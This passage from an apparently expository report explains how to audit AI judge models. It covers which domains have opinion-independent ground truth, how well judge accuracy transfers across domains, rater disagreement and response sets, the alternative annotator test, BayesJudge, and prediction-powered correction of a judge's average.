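Questions written before the event can also have unbalanced answers. About 71% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved had the answer no, partly because many of them asked whether a large institution would carry out a plan within three months. On a yes/no question, the lower of two probabilities always gets the better Brier score when the answer is no. A judge that always preferred the lower probability would therefore have picked the better-scoring forecast about 71% of the time without reading the reasoning. An auditor should report this rule's accuracy next to the judge's.

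Dropping questions that never resolve can also distort the results, because the remaining ones may be easier or concern better-documented subjects. *CruxBench* (2026) tests whether models can find questions whose answers would change a prediction market's forecast. The benchmark keeps questions that nobody can resolve and counts them as providing no information, so a model can't improve its average by proposing them.

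## Which domains have ground truth independent of opinion

Checking two election forecasts against the vote count shows which was closer, but there is no similar check for which of two condolence letters is better. Much of the work that AI judges grade lies between these cases. A procedure or an event settles part of the verdict, and people have to judge the rest.

### Four questions to ask about a domain

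An auditor can estimate how much of a verdict is independent of opinion by asking four questions.

1. *Does a procedure or an event fix the verdict?*
2. *Does it cover everything the judge grades?* A unit test shows whether a program works on certain inputs, but not whether another programmer can read it.
3. *Does the result arrive in time?* A result due in 2036 is no help in auditing a judge that a company will replace next spring.
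4. *Would competent people accept the result as settling the matter?*

The last question matters because anyone can invent a procedure. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that labels a comment derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has a definite label, but a poorly chosen list makes the labels misleading.

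| Domain | Does a procedure or event fix the verdict? | Does it cover everything? | Does it arrive in time? | Would competent people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, a proof checker | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical answers | Yes, a calculation | The result, not the reasoning | Yes, if someone has solved the problem | Yes, if the key is right |
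| Code function | Yes, running the code | Only the tested inputs | Yes | Usually, if the tests are sound |
| Code quality | Partly, later bugs and repair costs | No | Rarely | No |
| Medical diagnosis | Often, a biopsy or the course of the disease | The diagnosis, not the choice of tests | Yes, for past cases | Usually, but less so in psychiatry |
| Medical advice | Partly, the patient's later health | No, it omits what the patient wants | Sometimes | No |
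| Legal drafting | Partly, a court ruling | Only the disputed clause | Rarely | As binding, but not as a grade for the draft |
| Forecasts | Yes, the event | The probability, not the reasoning | Depends on the date | Yes, over many clear questions |
| Research ideas | Partly, an experiment | Whether the idea works, not whether it matters | After weeks or years | Only on whether it works |
| Prose style | No, sales and votes measure popularity | No | Sometimes | No |
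| Moral questions | Nothing that all sides accept | No | No | No |

Code and medicine each have two rows because whether ground truth is independent of opinion depends on what the judge grades, not on the subject. For example, maintainers might refuse to merge a patch that passes its tests.

Court rulings are only a partial check on the quality of legal drafting, and a biased one. Courts rule mainly on disputed clauses, and a well-drafted clause often prevents a dispute, so courts rarely rule on the good ones.

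Even in such fields, researchers can build a few items with nearly undisputed verdicts. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, has three AI judges grade each essay. For every case, the judges also grade the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. Few lawyers would dispute that the first deserves a much higher score than the other two. But a judge could pass this check and still be unable to tell a good essay from an average one.

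### How much of a human choice a program can predict

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer a way to measure how much a check leaves out. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of what people chose, such as which patches a project merged, which answers a questioner accepted and which stories readers voted for. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting the choice. The first used only programs that run on the text, the second added written criteria that a language model applied, and the third was a model trained directly on the texts and choices.

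A method's score is how often it rates a chosen text above one that people didn't choose, so guessing gets 0.5. For votes on short stories, the programs and written criteria together scored 0.665 (0.165 above guessing), and the trained model scored 0.792 (0.292 above). The programs and criteria therefore captured about 57% of the trained model's gain over guessing. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the task.

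Even on a website for mathematical questions, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept (0.55 at most), while written criteria such as "no jumps in the argument" reached about 0.65. Questioners may still care about correctness, because if most of the posted answers are correct, correctness can't explain the choice between them. The checks were also far less reliable than Lean checking a formal proof, since they were programs that a language model had written to examine ordinary text.

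These shares describe only what a trained model could predict, so they leave out any preferences the model failed to learn. They still give an auditor reason to be careful, because a judge that agrees perfectly with a correctness check could be poor at predicting which correct answer people prefer.

### Diagnosis and advice in medicine

Published medical cases usually end with a final diagnosis. Researchers can hide it, give a doctor or an AI system the rest of the case, and check whether the answer matches. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

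A known final diagnosis is much like an answer key for an auditor, and it has the same weaknesses. Someone has to decide whether a differently worded diagnosis matches, and the final diagnosis may itself be wrong. Journals also tend to publish unusual cases that doctors eventually solved, so results on those cases may not apply to ordinary patients.

No test result can show which advice is better when the answer depends on what the person cares about. Suppose two men have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery may remove it but can cause incontinence and impotence, while regular monitoring avoids those risks but leaves the cancer in place. One man may reasonably choose surgery and the other monitoring, because they care about different things.

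A patient's outcome doesn't show whether the medical advice was good, because good advice can precede a bad outcome by chance. Good forecasts can also miss, but luck averages out over many forecasts because each one can be compared with a result. A patient follows only one course, so nobody observes how the alternative would have turned out.

A randomised trial can fill part of this gap by comparing similar groups of patients. An auditor can check a claim such as "surgery improves survival" against trial results, but the results don't show how much weight a patient should give to survival.

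Studies of medical judges usually compare them with experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, including diagnosis and safety. The ranges seem to mix different statistics, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Checking diagnoses against outcomes could make these judges easier to audit, but diagnosis falls in the lower group here because the reference is expert opinion.

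How an auditor combines expert opinions can matter as much as the task. In one study cited in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreement with at least one expert is a very lenient standard, because when experts split between "good" and "bad", either verdict matches someone.

On advice, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between two AI answers to each question, with 25 questions in each field. A judge model agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges have improved since 2024, but when a newer judge disagrees with a psychologist, the disagreement still doesn't show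 which of them is wrong.

Changing the form of a question can also remove a checkable outcome. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turned exam questions with answer keys into open-ended ones. Because the original answer might no longer be the only correct one, the researchers used a judge model and tested it against medical experts. Cohen's kappa was 0.649, which is substantial agreement but much less reliable than an answer key.

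An auditor can split up a mixed response, checking the diagnosis against the known outcome, the factual claims against trials and reference works, and only the recommendation against a panel's judgment. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, similarly recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

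### What a panel's verdict means for moral questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a comforting lie to a dying relative, and 70 of 100 panel members say the chatbot should help. How an auditor should interpret this vote depends on what makes a moral verdict right, which philosophers disagree about.

Moral realism is the view that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, so everyone could be wrong about them. Its supporters point out that many societies accepted slavery, and that it seems right to call those societies mistaken, not merely different. Critics ask how anyone could detect such facts, since no measurement can settle disagreements about them. If moral realism is right, the panel's verdict is an estimate of the moral facts. Panel members who grew up in the same culture probably share some mistakes, and a larger panel from that culture would repeat them. A judge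 that contradicts the panel might be right, but the auditor has no outcome to check this against.

Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on human reasoning. In one common version, the right verdict is the one people would agree on after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. This explains why information and argument can improve moral views, without requiring moral facts independent of human thought. Critics reply that people might reflect carefully and still disagree, or that the answer would depend on who did the reflecting. If constructivists are right, a panel's verdict approximates the one people would reach after careful reflection. It should improve if members have more time, better information and a chance to hear objections, so a day-long discussion is a better reference than a thousand quick votes.

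Relativists hold that what is right depends only on what a given group accepts. This fits the moral variation between societies and gives an auditor a definite question to answer. Critics object that a reformer who opposes the majority of a group would be wrong by definition, as early opponents of slavery would have been. If relativism is right and the panel is the whole group, its verdict is the truth. If the panel's 100 members are a random sample of the group, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about nine points. A panel of Americans would provide little evidence of what is right in Japan.

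An auditor can report a result honestly without settling this debate. "The judge agreed with 83% of the verdicts of a panel of Kenyan adults" is correct on all three views. "The judge was 83% accurate on moral questions" follows only if the panel's verdicts are true.

Some apparent moral disagreements are about what a sentence means. Guerdan and colleagues give the example "William is such a Cheesehead!" An American may read this as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may read it as an insult from the Second World War. If the question includes who is speaking and to whom, the two readers may agree.

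Combined ratings can conceal how divided people are. In one dataset that Bavaresco and colleagues used, people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Individual raters matched the combined rating with a kappa of only 0.27. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, so it agreed with the combined rating less often than expected by chance. A realist could say that GPT-4o or the raters were wrong, while a relativist would first ask whose views the combined rating represents.

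To apply a particular group's norms, a judge has to be able to set its own aside. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges. They note that a request about alcohol counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but not elsewhere. They gave the judges definitions of "unsafe" that differed from the usual one and adjusted the correct labels to match.

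The judges classified user requests in four languages as "safe" or "unsafe". Their average accuracy was 67.2% with the usual definition of those labels, but 57.5% and 54.1% with two altered definitions. Guessing would get 50%. When the researchers kept the definitions but renamed the labels "Category 1" and "Category 2", accuracy rose to 68.1% for one altered definition but only to 55.9% for the other. Accuracy fell less under the altered definitions when the judges also saw a chatbot's reply to the request.

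The judges could follow unusual rules that didn't conflict with their training. Most scored above 95% on an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. An auditor who writes a group's norms into the prompt therefore can't assume the judge will follow them, and should include items where those norms differ from the judge's usual ones.

### Does accuracy in one domain predict accuracy in another?

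Auditors can measure a judge's accuracy on mathematics and code much more easily than on advice or style. If a judge does well on mathematics and code, auditors may be tempted to trust its verdicts on advice and style too.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 300 have checkable outcomes, and it is right on 285 of those, or 95%. Without an assumption about the other 700, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%. Whether the judge can be trusted overall depends on how well its accuracy on the checkable answers carries over to the rest.

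It is reasonable to expect some transfer, because a judge needs to read carefully, follow instructions and notice contradictions in any subject. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compared models' abilities in 56 subjects with a single measure of general ability. On a scale where 0 means that a subject follows general ability exactly, the median subject scored 0.106, although the most distinctive one scored 0.749. These results cover how well models answer questions rather than how well they judge, but Alloula and colleagues found that models with better scores on knowledge tests also tended to judge safety better, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two sets of prompts.

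Direct measurements of judges also show some transfer. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, reward models that did well on checked answers tended to do well on crowd votes. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on their own test, RewardBench 2, and the quality of the responses it picked for seven other benchmarks. Accuracy on mathematics was an especially good predictor of how well a model picked responses to mathematics and programming questions.

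Transfer is also easier between closely related tasks. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports that AI judges could transfer ratings of counselling quality from one collection of conversations to another. Experts had rated each collection on a different scale, but the three scales had a common origin.

Results are less encouraging for subjective questions. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models on RewardBench 2, which mostly rewards correctness, and on crowd votes about creative and everyday questions. Scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the crowd votes, so the model that led another by 25 points on the first test led it by at most nine on the second.

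The published scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.82, but three models from a single series had the top three scores on both. Among the other four, the model with the lowest correctness score did best on the subjective questions. The crowd votes were also noisy, which lowers every model's score. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 50 pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

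*Beyond Correctness* (2025) went further and removed differences that a judge could detect by looking for errors. Its 1,800 pairs of creative texts are similar in length and free of serious grammatical and factual mistakes. Trained annotators scored each text for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Two of the four reward models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error, but leaving one of them out raises the reward models' average only to 53.5%.

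One of those reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 73.1% in Malik and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets about 25%. On the creative texts it scored 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. Its success on RewardBench 2 evidently depended on differences that had been removed from the creative texts.

Random labels can't explain these low scores, because another reward model reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper attributes that model's results to reasoning before it gives a score. But two similar models, which also reason first, scored between 50% and 63%, and general-purpose reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than ordinary ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did find that reasoning judges trained better models on tasks without checkable answers, but it used another AI model to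 decide which models were better.

The best judge on one test may be mediocre on another test of the same subject. Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between judges' accuracy on three sets of safety questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on the multilingual set and the best on a set with recent slang. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. With 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. The slang set had 194 items, and chance probably affected some of the rankings.

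Malik and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. Of the 21 leading models they list, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge of mathematics, at 89.8%, and the worst judge of both safety and whether an answer stays on topic. The list exaggerates such contrasts because it includes only models with high averages, so a model that was weak on mathematics had to be strong elsewhere.

Selection is one reason to expect judges' accuracy on checkable items to overstate their accuracy on the rest. Items are checkable because they have short, definite answers, so a judge can often grade them by solving the problem and comparing results. The experiments with answer keys showed that judges do much worse on questions they can't solve, and a question such as which eulogy is more moving has no solution to find.

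The second is training. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct mathematics and working code, so a judge may have had far more practice on the kind of item an auditor can check. It may even have seen the test items. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with a program that checks answers improved models' open-ended responses only up to a point, and that further gains required a reward model and more open-ended prompts. The study concerns the models' own responses, but judging skills may follow the same pattern.

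A model can improve on checkable tasks while getting worse at others. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score chatbots on emotional support. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem more than reversed the drop, so the model had the ability but didn't use it by default. These scores are uncertain because the judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.40 with people's ratings of real conversations.

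Agreement between judges also falls as questions become more subjective. In *GIM* (2026), pairs of judges marked whether answers met written criteria. Their average kappa was 0.868 on quantitative reasoning and 0.682 on a category of more subjective constraints. If a criterion has a right answer, at least one of two judges who disagree must be wrong, so more disagreement is a sign of more mistakes.

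All the measurements on subjective questions use people's opinions as the reference. They can show whether a judge that is good at mathematics also agrees with people about style, but not whether it is right about style in any sense beyond that agreement. A moral realist would regard even perfect agreement with a panel as incomplete evidence that a judge is right about moral questions. An auditor can test whether accuracy transfers without relying on opinion only between checkable domains, for example by asking whether accuracy on mathematics and code predicts accuracy on forecasts. Good results there would make transfer to advice or ethics more plausible, but they would still come only from questions with checkable answers.

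## Auditing when competent raters disagree

Some items that auditors take to a panel are indeterminate, meaning that more than one verdict is reasonable. For example, raters can reasonably disagree about whether "Cheesehead" is an insult if they aren't told who said it to whom. If the reference accepts only one verdict on such an item, a judge that gives another reasonable one loses a point.

### What a majority label hides

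A majority vote gives a 51–49 split and a unanimous verdict the same label. An auditor who sees only the label can't tell whether a judge that disagrees with it has missed something obvious or agreed with 49 of 100 competent people.

In their 2024 paper, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two causes of indeterminacy. An ambiguous item lacks information that a rater needs. Missing context of this kind was behind many of the physicians' disagreements on HealthBench. A vague item doesn't make clear where to draw the line, as when a rater must decide whether a thorough but rambling answer is "helpful". Guerdan and colleagues argue that in both cases a model's verdict should count as correct if it fits any reasonable interpretation.

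An auditor can apply this rule without knowing every reasonable verdict. Suppose a judge matches the majority label on 80 of 100 yes/no items, and a check of a random sample suggests that both answers are reasonable on about 15 of the 100. If none of the 20 mismatches is among those 15 items, the judge is right 80% of the time. If 15 are, it is right 95% of the time. An auditor who knows which items have two reasonable answers can count the mismatches on them and narrow the range. The calculation assumes that the majority label is right on the other 85 items.

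The rule is fairer to the judge, but it makes the audit less informative, because a coin flip would also get full credit on the 15 items. To learn anything about a judge from these items, an auditor needs to know how many raters find each answer reasonable.

### Three reasons why ratings vary

Raters disagree for different reasons, and an auditor should not treat them all the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real differences in how people read an item from lapses of attention and from the effect of having to pick one option when two seem reasonable.

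Most rating tasks use a forced choice, so the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. A yes/no question has two options but three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic (the numbers are invented). If they all read it carefully, 50 would accept either answer. But 10 of those 50 read too quickly and notice only the harmless meaning. When the other 40 have to choose one answer, 30 pick "not toxic" and 10 pick "toxic".

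| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response sets after careful reading | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Response sets with lapses | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Forced choices | 30 | 70 | – |

The majority label is "not toxic", chosen by 70 of the 100 raters. But 60 of the 100 would include "toxic" in their response sets, and 70 would if every rater read carefully.

Guerdan and colleagues write this process as a product:

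O = F E θ

θ is the list of shares in the table's first row, which shows the response sets people would give after careful reading. E contains the probabilities that a lapse turns one response set into another, and F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each option. O is the list of forced choices the auditor sees. The model uses the same E and F for every rater, which is a simplification because some people are more careless than others.

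An auditor can't recover θ from O alone. The same 70–30 split would arise if 70 people accepted only "not toxic", 30 accepted only "toxic" and nobody accepted both. With another thousand raters, the auditor could measure the split more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for comparisons between two responses. If 60% of raters pick A when they can't call a tie, there may be no ties, or half the raters may see a tie while 30% prefer A and 20% prefer B.

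Response sets remove the effect of forced choice, but they still contain lapses. An auditor can look for lapses by including items with an obvious answer or by giving raters some items twice. According to Guerdan's documentation for the paper's software, hasty response sets are good enough for ranking judges, because every judge is compared with the same flawed ratings. They are less suitable for measuring how good a single judge is.

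### How two judges can swap places

Guerdan and colleagues test judges on two practical tasks. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block, and the researchers measure how often its decisions match the raters'. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how common a property is, for example, what share of a chatbot's answers are toxic, and the researchers measure how far its estimate is from the raters'.

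Both uses need a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of the raters include "toxic" in their response sets. The same rule applies to the judge, which rates each item several times.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 comments, all raters agree that 10 are toxic and 70 are harmless. The other 20 are like the comment in the table above, with lapses included. For each of these, 60% of raters accept "toxic", but only 30% choose it when they can pick just one answer.

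Judge A gets 72 of the 80 clear comments right, with four misses and four false alarms. It interprets the other 20 only as harmless. Judge B gets 76 of the clear comments right, with two misses and two false alarms. It accepts both answers on the other 20, but picks "toxic" when it must choose one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority of forced choices | 92% | 76% |
| Makes the raters' filtering decision (50% cutoff) | 72% | 96% |
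| Estimated share of toxic comments (raters: 30%) | 10% | 30% |

An audit with forced choices would select judge A, although judge B is better on the clear comments and detects that the other comments have two meanings. Judge B loses only because it chooses a different meaning from most people.

The ranking also depends on the cutoff. If the company blocks a comment only when at least 70% of raters accept "toxic", the 20 ambiguous comments should stay up. Judge A then makes the right decision on 92% of comments and judge B on 76%. With response sets, the company can choose a cutoff openly instead of leaving it to the raters' habits, but it still has to decide how cautious the filter should be.

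When the cutoff isn't known in advance, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full set of shares. For each option, the auditor takes the share of raters who accept it, subtracts the share of the judge's ratings that include it, and squares the difference. Summing these squares for each comment and averaging over all 100 comments gives an error of 0.24 for judge A and 0.12 for judge B. A judge that accepted everything would have an error of 0.84 in this example, because it would be wrong about one option on every clear comment.

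### The toxicity experiment

The first version of the 2025 study used five commercial models to judge toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of comments with human toxicity ratings. The judge that the usual method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one the researchers' method selected. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a gap of up to 31%, though on some tasks both methods pick the same judge. In an example from the software's documentation, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth when the audit uses forced choices.

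The 31% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the researchers describe a 0.28 increase in error on another task as an increase of 28%. In that task, judges decided whether summaries were fluent. Agreement with forced choices favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by that amount.

A more serious limitation is that the datasets contained no response sets from people. The judges answered both kinds of question, ten times per item, but the researchers had to assume how people would have answered. They represented this with one number per task, the share of people choosing the negative option, such as "not toxic", who would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented example, this share is 30 out of 70, or 43%. The judges' shares varied widely, from 10% to 53% on the fluency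 task, and the researchers tried values for people across the judges' range.

The number is the same for every item in a task, so it doesn't distinguish clear items from ambiguous ones. Under the model, a value of 43% would mean that 43 of 100 people accept "toxic" even for a comment that all 100 had called harmless. The experiments therefore show that forced choices can lead an auditor to choose a much worse judge, but how often this happens with real raters is still unknown.

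The ranking of judges can change even if people never consider both answers reasonable. The fluency result comes from a simulation in which people's forced choices and response sets were identical. It arose because the judges sometimes accepted both options and differed in which one they then picked.

The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues offer is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it, so that each response set has its own answer. An auditor who already has a large collection of forced choices can estimate F by asking people for both a forced choice and a response set on about 100 items. In the simulations, judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete response sets.

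If even that is impossible, the auditor can compare the judge's spread of verdicts with the raters' spread instead of with the majority label. The earlier version of the study recommends KL divergence for this, but the software's documentation recommends a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it isn't clear which works better.

Response sets may take raters longer when there are many options. They could be quicker for yes/no questions, since raters don't have to settle close calls, but the researchers haven't measured this.

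### The alternative annotator test

Sometimes an auditor only needs to decide whether a judge can replace a human rater, not how it ranks against other judges. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

As in the leave-one-out comparison for expert panels, the auditor leaves out one rater at a time, then checks for each item whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. For pass/fail verdicts, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict. For scores, it depends on the size of the differences. Three raters are enough because the test doesn't require a majority verdict from the remaining raters.

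The judge's advantage probability over rater j is the share of items on which it is at least as close as that rater:

ρ_j = (1/n) Σ_i 1[S(judge, i) ≥ S(rater j, i)]

Here n is the number of items that rater j rated, and S(judge, i) and S(rater j, i) are the closeness of the judge and the left-out rater to the remaining raters on item i. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Reversing the inequality gives the rater's advantage probability over the judge.

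Suppose a panel of lawyers rates 100 legal memos, and we compare the AI judge with one of the lawyers by how close each one's ratings are to those of the rest of the panel. The judge is closer on 15 memos, the lawyer is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count in favor of both, so the judge's advantage probability is 0.80 and the lawyer's is 0.85. The judge's score therefore doesn't mean that it beats the lawyer on 80% of the memos.

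The judge wins against a rater if its advantage probability is significantly greater than the rater's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance accounts for a judge model being cheaper than a person. With ε set at 0.20, the judge in the example needs to beat 0.65, and a paired t-test gives a statistic of about 2.5, which is significant. The auditor repeats this for every rater, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

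The result depends heavily on the allowance. With an allowance of 0.10, the judge's lead shrinks to 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 memos. With no allowance, the judge is behind. A pass therefore means the judge is close enough to a human rater given its lower cost, not that it is as good. The auditor should set the allowance before seeing the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models and ten datasets, whose raters ranged from crowd workers to experts. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones and passed on eight datasets. Giving the judge examples helped on most datasets. Asking it to reason step by step or combining several of its answers didn't bring similar gains.

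The test uses the ratings as given, so it doesn't remove the problem with forced choices. On the 20 ambiguous comments in the earlier example, judge A would match 70% of the raters and judge B only 30%, so A would pass more easily. But Calderon and colleagues allow different measures of closeness, so an auditor who has collected response sets could use a measure that compares the sets.

### Treating people and judges as uncertain

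The alternative annotator test compares a judge with people without estimating anyone's bias. In BayesJudge, Zhang and colleagues estimate the biases of people and judges together, along with how clear each item is.

Each comparison between responses A and B has three possible verdicts: A, tie and B. The parameter θ measures how strongly the comparison favours A, and τ measures how ambiguous it is. The probabilities of the three verdicts are in the ratio e^θ : e^τ : e^(−θ). With θ = 0.55 and τ = 0, an unbiased rater would choose A about 52% of the time, call a tie 30% of the time and choose B 17% of the time.

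Each human rater has a table of nine probabilities showing how their underlying view becomes a recorded rating. For example, one rater might record a tie as a win for A a quarter of the time. Each AI judge has a single number for its position bias.

An auditor can separate position bias from the judge's opinion of the responses by showing it both orders. If the judge prefers A at odds of 9 to 1 when A comes first and 1 to 1 when A comes second, the statistical model puts the odds due to the responses themselves at 3 to 1. Position triples those odds when A comes first and divides them by three when A comes second. With only one order, the auditor couldn't tell a strong preference from a strong position bias.

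The software updates its estimates of each rater's biases as new ratings arrive. For each comparison, it reports the probability of each verdict instead of a single label, so an auditor can send the most uncertain comparisons to more people.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 artificial comparisons with two simulated people and two simulated judges, and it recovered the biases they had built in. They then tested it on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, with three experts and five crowd workers as raters and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The method detected the judge's position bias and found different rating patterns for experts and crowd workers without information on who belonged to which group. Its estimates were also more uncertain for items on which people disagreed more.

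That is good evidence that BayesJudge can describe how raters behave. SummEval has no independent record of the correct verdicts, so the test couldn't show whether BayesJudge's verdicts are more often right.

The method also depends on assumptions that may fail. It assumes that raters usually record what they really think, and it uses a single table for each rater across all items, although a lawyer may be reliable on contracts and careless on tax. For judges, it models position bias but not a preference for long answers. If everyone prefers longer answers, the model cannot identify this as a bias and will score the longer response as better.

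### Resemblance and correctness

For items that have one right answer, all three methods measure how closely a judge resembles people, not whether it is right, so they can count against a judge that avoids a mistake most raters make. Calderon and colleagues assume that the true labels are unavailable, so they use the raters' collective verdicts as a substitute. When an answer key, a test or a later event can establish the right answer, an auditor should use it.

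For an indeterminate item, resemblance is closer to what the auditor wants to know. If a comment has two reasonable meanings, a good judge should recognise both, and people's response sets are evidence of what those meanings are. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people can mark an option as reasonable when it isn't. For example, 60 of 100 raters might mark a summary as faithful to its source because they overlooked a wrong date.

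An auditor can estimate how often raters accept wrong answers by mixing in items with known answers. If they often do, some of the apparent indeterminacy on other items is probably error too. It also helps to ask raters to explain when each option would be right. "It depends on whether the speaker is joking" points to a second reading, while "I wasn't sure" may only reflect a lack of knowledge.

This check is harder on moral questions because nobody can supply known answers that all sides accept, and because what a panel's verdict means depends on which view of morality is right.

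### Choosing the raters

Every method in this section requires choosing a population of raters, such as a chatbot's users in one country, women over 45 or licensed radiologists. The choice can change the reference as much as any statistical method. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's toxicity ratings varied with their own experience of harassment, their attitude to filtering online discussion and whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target. Even when people agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

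Suppose 80% of people in a frequently harassed group call a comment toxic, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the group makes up a tenth of the panel, 44% of the panel will call the comment toxic, and if it makes up half, 60% will. With a cutoff of 50%, changing the panel's makeup changes the label even though each group's views stay the same.

A panel that mirrors the general population isn't necessarily the fairest choice. If the harassed group receives most of the abusive comments, it has more at stake in the filter's decisions. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 paper describes an earlier system that predicts how each individual would rate an item and then combines the predictions using weights. The designer has to choose those weights, and the data can't determine them because they depend on whose views should count.

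The alternative annotator test can hide a minority view even when the panel includes people who hold it. For example, seven of ten raters might find a joke harmless and three find it offensive, while the judge calls it harmless. When the auditor leaves out one of the three, the judge agrees with seven of the other nine raters and the left-out rater agrees with only two, so the judge wins most easily against the people who disagree with it. When the auditor leaves out one of the seven, the judge and that rater each agree with six of the other nine, and this tie also counts in the judge's favour.

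An auditor who expects such a divide should recruit at least three raters from each group and run the test separately within each group. In this example, the judge would do well with the group of seven and badly with the group of three. The company would then know which users the disagreement affects, and would have to decide whether to use a different judge for some users, rewrite the instructions or accept the disagreement.

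## Auditing with few labels or none

Many companies can afford to have experts check a few hundred outputs, but not the tens of thousands that a judge model grades. A few hundred trusted labels are enough to correct the judge's average. An auditor with no trusted labels can still look for contradictions in the judge's verdicts, compare several judges with one another, or plant errors and count how many the judge finds. Such an audit can usually show only that a judge is bad, not that it is good.

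### Correcting a judge's average

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are correct. An AI judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them, but it may be too lenient. The company therefore picks another 200 answers at random and has both experts and the judge grade them.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 140 | 24 | 164 |
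| Judge: fail | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The judge passed 164 of the 200 answers and the experts passed 148, so the judge's average is 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 80% gives 72%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ J_i + (1/n) Σ (E_j − J_j)

J is 1 if the judge passes an answer and 0 if it fails it, and E is defined the same way for the experts. N is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and n is the number that the experts also checked.

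The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 74%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge passed 82% of the answers in the sample but only 80% of the others, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier.

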